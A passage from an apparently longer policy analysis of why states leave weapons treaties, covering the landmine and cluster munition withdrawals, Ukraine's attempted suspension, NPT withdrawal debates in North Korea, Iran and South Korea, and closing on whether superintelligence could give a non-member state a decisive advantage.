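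China's ambassador for disarmament said in February that his country would not join disarmament negotiations "at this stage", because Russia and the United States had to cut their arsenals first. On 19 November, Xi Jinping, Putin and Trump met in Shenzhen and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons", according to Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), but they set no limits or timetable. Xi's published remarks did not repeat the demand that the other two make deep cuts first, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). But on the morning of the meeting, Trump had told Fox News that the Chinese would stop building only if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons, which he called "a hard thing".

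The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) notes that the United States, Russia and China have held a formal nuclear dialogue with Britain and France since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament. It proposes that all five freeze the size of their forces while Washington and Moscow negotiate a successor to New START. A freeze would at least limit China's forces without requiring equal numbers. The day after the summit, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said it might become a starting point, but the Russian news site Lenta.ru (2026) reported that he saw no grounds to expect formal talks soon, either with the United States alone or with China as well.

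## Landmines and cluster munitions: leaving because Russia never joined

When the United States left the INF Treaty in 2019, it could cite a Russian violation as well as China's missiles. The five European countries that left the Ottawa landmine convention between December 2025 and February 2026 could cite only Russia, which had never joined the convention and so had not violated it. Lithuania had already left the Convention on Cluster Munitions in March 2025 for much the same reason.

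An anti-personnel mine explodes when a person steps on it or comes near. A cluster munition is a bomb, rocket or shell that scatters smaller bomblets, and any that fail to explode can kill people years later, as mines do. Members of the Ottawa convention of 1997 may never use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. They must also destroy their stocks within four years and clear their mined land within ten. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that 94 countries have finished destroying their stocks, a total of more than 55 million mines. The cluster munitions treaty, agreed in Dublin in 2008, has similar rules. Russia, China and the United States have not joined either treaty.

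UN talks on mines in the mid-1990s achieved little because every state had to agree, and the heaviest users would not. Canada and a group of small and middle powers negotiated a complete ban among themselves, outside those talks. The states that joined therefore knew from the start that the largest armies would keep their mines. They gave up the weapon mainly to spare civilians, without requiring their enemies to do the same.

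### Six notices of withdrawal

Neither treaty has a supreme interests clause. A member can leave by giving the UN secretary-general six months' notice and a full explanation of its reasons. But if it is at war when the six months end, it stays bound until the war is over.

| State | Treaty | Notice | Took effect | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Cluster munitions | 6 September 2024 | 6 March 2025 | A country in the region stayed out, invaded Ukraine and used the weapon widely |
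| Estonia | Landmines | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Russia's war, and the threat to its neighbours |
| Latvia | Landmines | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Russia's invasion; no alternative can replace mines |
| Lithuania | Landmines | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Russia is outside the treaty and has mined Ukraine |
| Finland | Landmines | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | The need to prepare for a long, large-scale war |
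| Poland | Landmines | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | An enemy could exploit Poland's restraint |

Lithuania's first withdrawal was from the cluster munitions convention. According to its notice, in the United Nations' *Lithuania* (2024), it had signed early to set an example and had hoped that every other state in the region would join. Russia never did, and neither did Lithuania's allies Estonia, Latvia, Poland and Finland. Before parliament voted to leave in July 2024, the defence minister argued that a country preparing to defend itself should not begin by announcing which weapons it would not use, as Lex International's *Lithuania’s withdrawal from the Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2024) records. No state had left a humanitarian disarmament treaty before, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *Statement of the President of the 12MSP* (2024).

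Of the five countries that left the Ottawa convention, Poland made the plainest argument about states outside the treaty. It wrote in the United Nations' *Poland* (2025) that membership put it at a "grave disadvantage", because hostile states could exploit "the military asymmetry created by our legal and moral restraint". Lithuania was the only one to mention that Russia is not a party, and it added in the United Nations' *Lithuania* (2025) that Ukraine's membership had not kept Russian mines out of Ukraine. Estonia and Latvia wrote about Russia's war. Finland's three-sentence explanation, in the United Nations' *Finland* (2025), does not name Russia.

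A defender's mines don't neutralise an attacker's mines. If Russia had joined the Ottawa convention and destroyed its stockpile, its neighbours would still fear its tanks and infantry, and would want mines to stop them almost as much as they do now. Russia's absence from the convention made their withdrawals easier to justify, but its army was the main reason for them. George W. Bush similarly cited the threat from rogue states when he left the ABM Treaty.

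### The military case for mines

Finland has a 1,340-kilometre border with Russia and fewer than six million people. Vilnius, the Lithuanian capital, is about 30 kilometres from Belarus, a Russian ally. A defender with so little room can't give up ground to gain time, so anything that delays an attack until NATO reinforcements arrive is valuable.

The Tallinn research institute ICDS (2026) describes how mines cause that delay. They slow attackers, even those with clearing equipment, and push them into places that artillery and drones already cover. They tend to maim rather than kill, so other soldiers have to carry the wounded away, and they frighten the rest. The Baltic states are building a defensive belt up to 50 kilometres deep along their borders with Russia and Belarus, and plan to add anti-personnel mines only if fighting starts.

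Russia's minefields in Ukraine are the best recent evidence that minefields work. After Ukraine retook more than 6,000 square kilometres in the summer and autumn of 2022, General Sergei Surovikin ordered a fortified line more than 800 kilometres long, with trenches, obstacles and dense minefields in several layers. The line played a large part in stopping Ukraine's counteroffensive in the summer of 2023.

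This is good evidence for minefields in general and much weaker evidence for leaving the Ottawa convention, which does not cover anti-vehicle mines. Members may lay those freely, and may also dig ditches, fire artillery and fly drones. The Surovikin line combined all of these with anti-personnel mines, against an attacker who had little air cover, and ICDS does not try to separate the effects of the two kinds of mine. Anti-personnel mines probably helped, because they make it dangerous for soldiers to lift anti-vehicle mines by hand and hinder the kind of small groups on foot that Russia has used heavily since 2024. But nobody has shown how much they helped. Russia also had more than half a year to prepare its line, whereas the Baltic armies might have days.

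The governments that left did not offer much proof either. Estonia called its withdrawal "limited and proportionate" in the United Nations' *Estonia* (2025), but based it on the "assumption" that anti-personnel mines could greatly restrict an invader's movement. Latvia simply asserted, in the United Nations' *Latvia* (2025), that alternatives could not replace the mines. Their armies may have better evidence that they prefer not to publish.

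In a 1996 study of 26 conflicts since 1940, however, the International Committee of the Red Cross found little support for the claim that anti-personnel mines were indispensable. A border minefield was expensive and dangerous to maintain, and it hardly delayed anyone unless troops watched it and could fire on it. Armies had rarely managed to mark and map their mines properly in battle, and had often suffered casualties from them. The study is thirty years old, and drones now make it much easier to watch a minefield from a distance, but they can also find and attack infantry themselves, which reduces the need for mines.

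My reading of this evidence would be too generous to either side if it ignored the stakes, which for Estonia or Latvia include occupation.

Under the earlier inequality, a small improvement in the chance of preventing that outcome can outweigh the harm from leaving if that harm is also small.

### Harm to civilians, and to other treaties

Mines and unexploded ordnance mostly harm civilians, often long after the fighting ends. They killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most in five years, and about 84 percent of them were civilians, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links the total to new use, production and acquisition of mines. The five countries that left the treaty did not add to the total, since all of them were still members for nearly the whole year, and Myanmar and Syria accounted for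 half of the casualties. The figures are better evidence of what mines would do in Poland or Finland after a war than of the effects of leaving the treaty. In Ukraine, mines and other explosives may contaminate some 132,000 square kilometres, more than a fifth of the country.

Lithuania has promised to fence and mark its minefields, keep records of them and start clearing them as soon as the fighting stops. The Red Cross study gives reason to doubt that an army under attack could do all this. Modern mines can destroy themselves after a set time, but ICDS accepts that some will fail to. Lithuania also said that bomblets from newer cluster munitions were less likely to be left unexploded, but the older kinds remain in wide use. Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, 87 percent of them civilians, according to MAG (2026), a mine-clearing charity.

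A country that lays mines on its own land mostly endangers its own people, and its voters can weigh that risk against the danger of invasion. Lithuania's parliament voted 107 to 0, with three abstentions, to leave the Ottawa convention, Babel reported. Leaving also weakens the ban, which is harder to justify in this way because it may endanger people in countries far from Russia.

Norway also borders Russia but has stayed in the treaty. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, said in April 2025 that weakening the commitment would reduce the stigma attached to mines and make it easier for warring parties elsewhere to use them. Norway gives up less by keeping the ban than Finland would, because Norway's border with Russia is about a seventh as long as Finland's and lies in the Arctic.

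Campaigners had warned of wider damage when Lithuania left the cluster munitions convention. On 6 March 2025, when the withdrawal took effect, the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *Statement of the 13MSP Presidency on Lithuania’s effective withdrawal* (2025) called it unprecedented and said it risked eroding the norms against the weapon. Twelve days later, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Ottawa convention. They must have been preparing the recommendation for some time, so the timing is weak evidence that Lithuania's withdrawal influenced them, but it was reasonable to fear that one withdrawal would make the next easier.

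### Ukraine tries to suspend the treaty

Ukraine had a stronger military case for leaving than any of the five, but it could not lawfully do so. It joined the Ottawa convention in 2006 with one of the largest stocks of mines in the world, which it never finished destroying. After invading in 2022, Russia mined Ukrainian territory on a vast scale. In November 2024 the United States agreed to send Ukraine anti-personnel mines, although the convention forbids members to acquire them.

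Ukraine could not make a withdrawal take effect while it was at war, so it announced a suspension instead. Parliament approved the suspension in July 2025 with 299 votes, to last until Russia's aggression completely stops, as Bereziuk reports in *Ukraine will suspend participation in the Convention*. The formal notice, in the United Nations' *Ukraine* (2025), is a single sentence that gives the Vienna Convention as the legal basis without naming an article, and dates the suspension to the day before Ukraine sent the notice. The Ukrainian law relied on Article 62, which covers changed circumstances, according to Human Rights Watch (2025).

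*Ukraine’s Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026), written by the Geneva law professor Robert Kolb for the Lieber Institute, examines the possible legal grounds for the suspension. Russia's use of mines does not breach the treaty, because Russia never joined it. Even if Russia had joined, the rule that allows a state to suspend a treaty after another party breaches it would probably not help Ukraine, because the rule excludes provisions that protect people in humanitarian treaties. Ukraine also cannot claim that obeying the treaty has become impossible, since obeying it only puts Ukraine at a disadvantage in battle.

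Ukraine's remaining argument is that circumstances had changed, and Kolb is more open to it than most of Ukraine's critics. Article 62 excludes changes that the parties actually foresaw, not all those they could have foreseen. Ukraine may also have joined on the unspoken assumption that it would not have to fight an invader who used mines freely. But no international tribunal has accepted this plea since the Vienna Convention came into force in 1980. The plea is especially hard to make here because a ban on using a weapon is mainly a rule for wartime, so the outbreak of a war can hardly transform it. ICDS finds Ukraine's argument difficult to sustain for the same reason. Even a valid plea would not have taken effect immediately, because the other parties must have time to object.

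Several members objected, including Norway, Switzerland, Austria, Belgium, New Zealand and Colombia, according to Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm*. In December 2025 the members' annual meeting concluded that the convention does not allow suspension and that Ukraine remains bound by it. This conclusion has had little practical effect. Landmine Monitor, the campaigners' yearly survey, found in 2026 that Ukraine had been using anti-personnel mines. Other members could try to take Ukraine to court, but few governments would want to sue a country under invasion over how it defends itself.

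### Why the withdrawals came in 2025

Russia's absence from the Ottawa convention can't by itself explain the withdrawals, because Russia had been outside it since 1997. Finland and Poland joined in 2012, four years after Russia invaded Georgia. Neither left when Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and Finland finished destroying about a million mines the following year.

The invasion of 2022 is the obvious cause. In a speech to the Ottawa convention's remaining members in December 2025, Lithuania said it had joined in 2003 believing that diplomacy and disarmament could guarantee peace in Europe, and that the war had "shattered" this belief (Republic of Lithuania, 2025). But more than three years passed between the invasion and the first notices of withdrawal from the convention, and several things changed in that time. The fighting of 2023 showed how well minefields could hold up an attack. In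 February 2025 Danish military intelligence estimated that Russia could be ready for a regional war around the Baltic Sea about two years after the fighting in Ukraine stopped or froze. In early March the United States briefly cut off military aid to Ukraine, which made its promises to Europe look less certain. None of the notices mentions the aid cutoff, but doing so would have been undiplomatic.

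The Ottawa convention's withdrawal rules gave its members another reason to hurry. Withdrawal takes effect six months after notice, but not while the member is at war. A member that waited until it was attacked, or gave notice less than six months before, would still be bound during the war, as Ukraine was. According to ICDS, the five left while they still lawfully could. The drafters meant the wartime rule to keep members in when they were most tempted to use mines, but it gave Russia's neighbours a reason to leave in peacetime. Kolb worries that it may also discourage states from joining such treaties at all.

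Lithuania's example probably mattered less than the shared threat. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland announced their decision together, and Finland was already considering leaving at the time, as Baltic Sentinel reported. But Lithuania's example may have affected the timing and the political backlash. Its first withdrawal had drawn expressions of regret but no sanctions, which showed the others that leaving would bring little backlash, and leaving as a group reduced it further. Ukraine's president signed the decree withdrawing his country on 29 June 2025, two days after the three Baltic states gave notice.

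The withdrawals have not spread beyond Russia's neighbourhood. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) counted 166 members before the five exits took effect. Lebanon has since joined, and the total in November 2026 was 162, so no sixth member had completed a withdrawal. The remaining members had little reason to follow. Poland's mines give a country in Africa or Latin America no reason to want its own, and that country can still get the treaty's benefits, such as help with clearing its land, without Poland as a member. Five departures could have had a much larger effect if the weapon had threatened other members.

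### What the countries have bought

Leaving the convention has been quicker than making new mines. In July 2025 Reuters reported that Lithuania and Finland would start producing them in 2026, for themselves and for Ukraine. Lithuania's defence ministry planned to open formal talks on buying or producing mines only once the country's withdrawal took effect, according to LRT's *Lithuania formally withdraws from Ottawa Convention* (2025). Finland began its preparations in January 2026. By October its army wanted a million mines from Finnish manufacturers for about €100 million, with production starting in 2028, but it was still asking companies if they were interested and had signed no contract, Demokraatti's *Puolustusvoimat* (2026) reported. About half a dozen firms could do the work. Poland also plans large-scale production, and Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) reports that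 the two countries plan to make millions of mines.

If Finland keeps to its schedule, it will get its first new mines about three years after it gave notice. The announcement may deter Russia a little in the meantime, as ICDS argues, though Russia can also find out when the mines are due. The delay supports the case for leaving early, because a country that waited for clear signs of an attack would lack both mines and the legal right to use them. It also means that the withdrawals have so far added almost nothing to the defences of the countries that left.

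## Nuclear weapons: why most countries stayed in when others built the bomb

Five European countries left the landmine ban because they feared Russia, which had never joined it. Nuclear weapons are far more dangerous in an outsider's hands than mines, and they come closer than any other weapon to giving their owner a decisive advantage. One bomb could destroy the centre of Seoul or Tokyo, and no missile defence is sure to stop it. Yet the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has lost at most one member, when it should have lost many by now if members reasoned about the bomb as Russia's neighbours did about mines.

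The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970. Five members may keep nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, all of which had tested them before 1967. The other members agree not to build them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in return for access to civil nuclear technology and a vague promise that the five will pursue disarmament. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s. Nine have it today, and four of them do not accept the treaty's limits. The warhead figures below are the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's estimates for January 2025.

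| State | Relation to the NPT | First test | Warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Never signed | 1974 | 180 |
| Pakistan | Never signed | 1998 | 170 |
| Israel | Never signed | None confirmed | 90 |
| North Korea | Joined in 1985, announced withdrawal in 1993 and 2003 | 2006 | 50 |

### North Korea's two withdrawals

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let the IAEA's inspectors start work until 1992. They soon found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. When the agency demanded access to two suspected waste sites, North Korea announced on 12 March 1993 that it was leaving the treaty. The NPT's supreme interests clause requires three months' notice, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect. Under an October 1994 agreement with the United States, it froze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel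 oil and a promise of two power reactors.

The agreement collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors and announced on 10 January 2003 that it would leave the treaty the next day, saying that only one day of the old notice period was left. Many parties to the treaty reject that claim, and also object that a state should not be able to escape the consequences of a violation by leaving.

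The members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty have never ruled on whether North Korea, which announced its withdrawal, is still a member. At their 2003 meeting, the chairman kept North Korea's nameplate so that nobody had to decide whether to put it on a table. The UN Security Council demanded in 2006 that North Korea retract its announcement, but Finke slightly overstates the position in writing that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal.

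When North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 1993, it complained of American military exercises with South Korea and of biased inspectors. When it did so again in 2003, it complained of American hostility. It did not blame a country outside the treaty either time. North Korea's neighbours would have the best claim to be responding to a nuclear-armed outsider if they left, but they are still members.

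### Iran is still a party

As of late November 2026, no other state has withdrawn from the NPT, though Iran is openly considering it. On 23 November its foreign ministry spokesman said Iran was still a party and had not decided to leave, but that the discussion continued, according to Ayna.az's *Rəsmi Tehran* (2026). Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Fars* (2026) reported that the head of the Iranian parliament's national security committee said parliament could quickly pass a withdrawal law once the country's leaders decided. Another senior official, Mohsen Rezaei, has said Iran may leave if military attacks on it resume, according to the Russian news agency Sputnik.

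Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and attacked the country again in 2026. Iranians who want to leave the NPT can therefore complain of attacks by both a member, the United States, and a non-member, Israel. One lawmaker who submitted a withdrawal bill in September argued that after two attacks the treaty had brought Iran nothing but harm.

Iran's membership also gives other countries much less assurance than it used to. Before the 2025 strikes, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which is close to weapons grade. It has not said what happened to this stock and has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites since the strikes, Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. Iran says it cannot discuss inspections while the American president is threatening more attacks, according to Naharnet's *Iran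 tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*. In September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council for breaking its inspection agreement. Russia and China voted against, and because both have a veto in the council, action there is unlikely, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

A second Iranian member of parliament said that Iran should leave the treaty only once it had a nuclear weapon, and warned that even debating withdrawal could bring further harm, the Egyptian newspaper Veto reported. This is cynical but makes military sense, because a country that gives three months' notice before it has a bomb warns its enemies while it still can't use one to deter them. Finland ran no comparable risk when it left the landmine convention, because no country was going to attack it to stop it making mines.

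The same logic leads some governments to cheat while remaining in the treaty. Iraq and Libya ran secret weapons programmes, and Syria built a reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007. The NPT's record is less impressive if one counts every defection and not only withdrawals, but it is still much better than Kennedy expected.

### What kept South Korea and Japan in

South Korea tried to get a bomb long before North Korea had one. In 1971 the United States withdrew one of its two army divisions from the country. President Park Chung Hee doubted that the rest would stay, so he started a secret weapons programme and negotiated to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. The United States threatened to block loans for a power reactor and to reconsider the alliance. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975 and cancelled the French plant the next year. American pressure worked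 because South Korea depended so heavily on American help.

The question arose in Japan after China's first nuclear test, in October 1964. A few months later, Prime Minister Eisaku Sato privately told President Johnson that he thought Japan should have nuclear weapons if China did. Johnson assured him that the United States would defend Japan. In 1967 Sato announced that Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, make them or allow them on its territory. Japan signed the NPT in 1970 but took six years to ratify it, partly because it wanted to be sure that inspections would burden its nuclear industry no more than Europe's.

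Both countries have since relied on an American promise to defend them, with nuclear weapons if necessary. This "nuclear umbrella" is a permitted response, because the NPT forbids members to acquire or control nuclear weapons but not to have an ally that would use them. It is an odd one because it is a response in kind by another country. South Korea controls the masks and conventional weapons that let it do without a chemical arsenal, but the umbrella's value depends on whether North Korea's leaders believe that an American president would use nuclear weapons.

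The United States has tried to make the promise more believable. In the Washington Declaration of April 2023, it agreed to consult South Korea on nuclear planning through a new joint group, and South Korea reaffirmed that it would stay in the NPT. An American submarine armed with nuclear missiles visited Busan that July, the first such visit in about four decades.

Leaving the NPT would also endanger South Korea's and Japan's electricity and trade. South Korea gets about 30 percent of its power from nuclear reactors and imports all the enriched uranium they use. NPT members may supply nuclear fuel to countries without recognised arsenals only under IAEA inspection, and the United States can demand the return of what it has supplied if the buyer explodes a nuclear device. American law also requires sanctions on any country that tests a nuclear device, except the five recognised nuclear powers.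 South Korea and Japan import most of their energy and depend on exports, so wider sanctions would hurt them far more than they have hurt North Korea.

Inspections help Japan and South Korea trust each other. At the end of 2024, Japan owned about 44 tons of plutonium separated from used fuel. Most of it was in Britain and France, but about 8.6 tons were in Japan. The IAEA estimates that a first bomb needs roughly 8 kilograms, so the plutonium in Japan would be enough for about a thousand bombs. South Korea can accept this partly because inspectors track the material. If either country ended inspections, the other would have to guess what it was doing.

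The cost of building the weapons is a smaller obstacle. France spends roughly €6 billion a year on its nuclear forces, which would be about 15 percent of South Korea's defence budget. South Korea could afford that, but it would also have to bear the cost of the sanctions and might have to replace American troops.

None of this quite explains Japan's restraint. Japan has the same ally as South Korea and similar economic worries, but its public has remained far more hostile to nuclear weapons, surely in large part because of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In December 2025 an official in the prime minister's office told reporters that Japan ought to have its own nuclear weapons. Such a remark would hardly have been news in South Korea, but the Japanese government quickly repeated that its policy had not changed.

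### The South Korean debate

In a Gallup Korea survey of 1,001 adults in late August 2026, 65 percent were in favour of South Korea having nuclear weapons and 30 percent were against. The share in favour was 78 percent among supporters of the conservative People Power Party and 60 percent among those of the governing Democratic Party (Kim Da-woon, *우리나라도 핵무장 해야*, 2026). The Asan Institute, a Seoul think tank, had found 76 percent in favour in 2025, though differences in wording make the two surveys hard to compare.

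These majorities are less firm than they look. In a 2023 survey by the Korea Institute for National Unification, a state research body, support fell from 60 percent to under 40 when interviewers mentioned consequences such as sanctions or the end of the American alliance. The people who would have to manage those consequences are also more cautious: a small majority of the South Korean officials, scholars and business leaders whom CSIS surveyed for a 2024 report opposed a bomb. The public also does not seem to expect a war. In the 2026 Gallup survey, 70 percent thought South Korea's military was stronger than the North's, and only 39 percent thought the North might start a war.

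South Korea's government opposes building the bomb even though most of its supporters want it. President Lee Jae Myung said in June 2026 that "we cannot pursue nuclear armament ourselves", and warned that a South Korean bomb could have domino effects in the region, according to Space War's *South Korea should not give up on North's denuclearisation*. South Korean authorities have also repeatedly cited the threat of sanctions as a reason not to build one, according to Sputnik's *民调：逾60%韩国人支持韩国拥有核武器* (2026).

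However, South Korea is getting closer to the technology. At a summit in October 2025, Trump agreed to let it build nuclear-powered submarines, which will carry conventional weapons. Under a plan published in May 2026, it will build at least three, fuelled by low-enriched uranium that is unsuitable for bombs, and launch the first in the mid-2030s. The United States also said in November 2025 that it supported a process leading to South Korean enrichment and reprocessing for peaceful purposes. With enrichment and reprocessing plants, South Korea could make material for a bomb much sooner after leaving the NPT than it could today. Other countries therefore have reason to worry, though the plants would also make it less urgent for South Korea to build a bomb.

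The main argument for leaving is that the American guarantee is getting weaker. North Korea could not strike American cities when the United States first made the guarantee. It now has intercontinental missiles, so a president who retaliated for the destruction of Seoul might lose Los Angeles. Sang Hyun Lee, the head of a Seoul research institute, says in *Asymmetric WMD Threats* (2021) that North Korea's progress is eroding confidence in the ability and will of the United States to keep its promises. Trump has added to the doubts. The Taiwanese news site Newtalk (2026) reported that in August 2026 he ordered a sharp reduction in the main annual exercise of American and South Korean forces.

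The political scientists Jennifer Lind and Daryl Press argued in the *Washington Post* in 2021 that South Korea could lawfully leave the NPT, because North Korea's nuclear weapons are the kind of extraordinary event that the treaty's withdrawal clause covers. They are probably right about the law. In their view, a South Korean bomb would deter the North without asking Americans to risk their own cities, and might preserve the alliance by making it less dangerous for the United States. Trump said in 2016 that he was open to South Korea and Japan having nuclear weapons.

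But a doubtful guarantee can still deter. Before attacking, Kim Jong Un would have to be confident that the United States would not retaliate, and if he were wrong, he would probably lose his country. President Charles de Gaulle of France doubted in 1961 that the United States would trade New York for Paris, but the Soviet Union never tested the guarantee. Sang Hyun Lee wants a modernised nuclear umbrella and does not recommend leaving the NPT. He mentions proposals to copy NATO, where some members' air forces train to carry American nuclear bombs.

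South Korea would also have to survive the time between leaving the treaty and having a usable arsenal. It has no enrichment or reprocessing plants, and estimates of the time needed range from several months to several years. During that time it might lose the American guarantee with nothing to replace it, and North Korea would have a reason to attack before the weapons were ready. American support for going ahead seems unlikely. In a survey of 1,207 Americans in August and September 2026, 71 percent opposed a South Korean bomb, though most supported the country's plan for nuclear-powered submarines, according to The Korea Times' *Majority of Americans support S. Korea's nuclear-powered submarine project* (2026).

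Lee Jae Myung's fear that one country's bomb would lead others to build their own also has some support. *Japan, South Korea not for nuclear weapons* (Dang, 2026) describes a new CSIS survey suggesting that if either country acquired the bomb, support for doing the same could rise rapidly in the other. If South Korea went first and Japan followed, South Korea would have a deterrent against North Korea but also a nuclear-armed Japan next door. Japan may not be a military threat today, but few South Koreans would welcome its having nuclear weapons.

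The earlier inequality shows how much depends on the guarantee. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that North Korea's weapon is certain (p = 1), that it could cause a loss of 1,000, and that South Korea would lose 100 by leaving the NPT.

- If the guarantee removes 90 percent of the loss and a South Korean bomb would raise this to 95 percent, leaving gains 50 and South Korea should stay.
- If confidence in the guarantee falls so far that it removes only 70 percent, and a South Korean bomb alone would remove 85 percent, leaving gains 150 and South Korea should go.
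- If the dangerous years before the bomb is ready reduce that 85 percent to an average of 75, leaving gains only 50 and South Korea should stay after all.

A failing guarantee also strengthens the case for leaving by giving South Korea less of an alliance to lose, so the loss from leaving might fall below 100. The case against leaving is persuasive while American troops remain in the country and the United States keeps repeating its promise. It would be much weaker if the troops left, as Park Chung Hee's reaction in the 1970s suggests. Exposed members have stayed in the NPT largely because of their allies' security guarantees, which are outside the treaty and which its other members do not control.

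### Why pressure did not stop North Korea

If countries outside the treaty could be prevented from getting the bomb, their neighbours would not need to consider leaving it. North Korea shows how hard this can be, even with a small, poor country. In 1994 the United States considered bombing its reactor at Yongbyon, but American commanders estimated that a war could kill or wound 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean troops in the first 90 days. The United States instead negotiated a freeze that halted plutonium production for eight years.

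The Security Council imposed sanctions after North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006 and made them much tougher in 2016 and 2017. The sanctions banned North Korea's exports of coal, textiles and seafood and restricted its oil imports. North Korea kept testing, and its sixth test, in September 2017, had a yield of 70 to 280 kilotons, according to figures that Sang Hyun Lee collected, compared with at most 2 kilotons for its first. China remained its main trading partner, and in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored violations.

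The sanctions may still have slowed the programme and discouraged other countries from building the bomb, though both effects are hard to measure. But they came too late to achieve their main purpose. A government that already has nuclear weapons, and believes its survival depends on them, will accept a great deal of poverty to keep them, especially when most of it falls on people outside the government.

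Lee Jae Myung has in effect accepted this. According to The Korea Times' *President Lee plans to call for phased denuclearization of N. Korea* (2026), he wants North Korea to stop its programme, then reduce it and finally dismantle it, and he told the press in September 2026 that the North's progress had made an all-at-once approach unrealistic. The Jerusalem Post's *South Korea urges Donald Trump to ease North Korea sanctions* reports that he has also urged the United States to ease sanctions in return for a freeze. A freeze would be worth having, since each additional warhead makes the North harder to deter or disarm, but it would also reward a country for breaking the treaty and leaving it.

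Force has worked better against countries that did not yet have a bomb and could not retaliate so terribly. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 as well as the Syrian one in 2007. But Iraq responded to the first attack with a larger, secret programme, and the 2025 strikes on Iran left the world knowing less about its uranium than before. (Some draft AI treaties would also permit force, against a state building superintelligence.)

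### The waiver for India

India was much harder to isolate than North Korea, and after three decades the main nuclear exporters stopped trying. India's 1974 test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The exporters responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and in 1992 they agreed not to sell reactors or fuel to countries outside the five recognised nuclear-weapon states unless inspectors had access to all their nuclear sites. India refused, and by 2008 it was so short of uranium that its power reactors were running at about half capacity.

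In 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed to end this embargo. India promised to separate its civil reactors from its military ones, open the civil ones to inspection and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. On 6 September 2008 the suppliers group, which then had 45 members and decided by consensus, exempted India from the 1992 rule. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand had resisted until the end.

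Critics called the waiver a reward for holding out. NPT members had given up the bomb and opened all their nuclear sites to inspectors to buy reactors and fuel. India could now buy them too, while keeping its bombs and leaving eight of its 22 reactors uninspected. Imported fuel for its power stations would also free its own uranium for weapons. India's arsenal has roughly tripled since, although competition with China and Pakistan might have led it to build as many warheads without the waiver. Pakistan demanded the same treatment but did not get it, and has since blocked negotiations on a treaty to end the production of material for bombs.

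The waiver's defenders replied that 34 years of denying India nuclear trade had not disarmed it, and that continuing to do so would not either. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, supported the waiver because it would bring more of India's reactors under inspection. India had also kept its nuclear technology largely to itself, whereas the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had sold his country's to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Nor had India violated the NPT, since it had never signed it. The Bush administration also wanted to build up India as a counterweight to China, which probably mattered more to it than the number of reactors under inspection.

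No member has left the NPT because of the waiver, so the worst predictions about it were wrong. But it made the penalties for building a bomb look more temporary. The United States had imposed sanctions on India after its 1998 tests and lifted most of them within about three years. South Koreans who favour a bomb can point to this as evidence that their allies would forgive them too. The comparison makes their case look stronger than it is, since India had no American security guarantee to lose and depended much less on foreign trade. Still, a government deciding whether to leave will consider how long the penalties would last, and India's experience suggests that they may be brief for a large country with useful friends.

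## Could a country outside an AI agreement gain a decisive advantage?

None of the weapons in the earlier cases gave a country outside the treaty a decisive advantage. North Korea, for example, has had nuclear weapons for twenty years but still can't impose its will on South Korea, because the United States could destroy it in return. Some researchers and company leaders think superintelligence, meaning AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks, would give a country that advantage. If they are right, and a country outside an AI treaty could build it, members would have a much stronger reason to leave than in any earlier case.

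### Where the idea comes from

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. Bostrom argued that whether the first project to build superintelligence would get such a lead depends largely on how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that took days or weeks, the leader would probably finish before anyone else had started. If it took decades, several countries would probably go through the change at about the same time. If it took months or a few years, either outcome would be possible.

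The closest historical case is the American monopoly on atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949. The United States did not use this monopoly to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. It might have failed if it had tried, because it had few bombs at first and the Soviet army was in the middle of Europe. Even a monopoly on the most powerful weapon is decisive only if the owner is able and willing to use it before the monopoly ends.

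More recent writers have focused on military power. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who expects countries with superintelligence to have "complete dominance over those who don't". It also quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who wants democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". The paper sets out two conditions for these predictions to come true, without arguing that they are right. Military power would have to grow so fast that rivals could not keep up or interfere, and superintelligence would have to stop a nuclear power from credibly threatening to retaliate.

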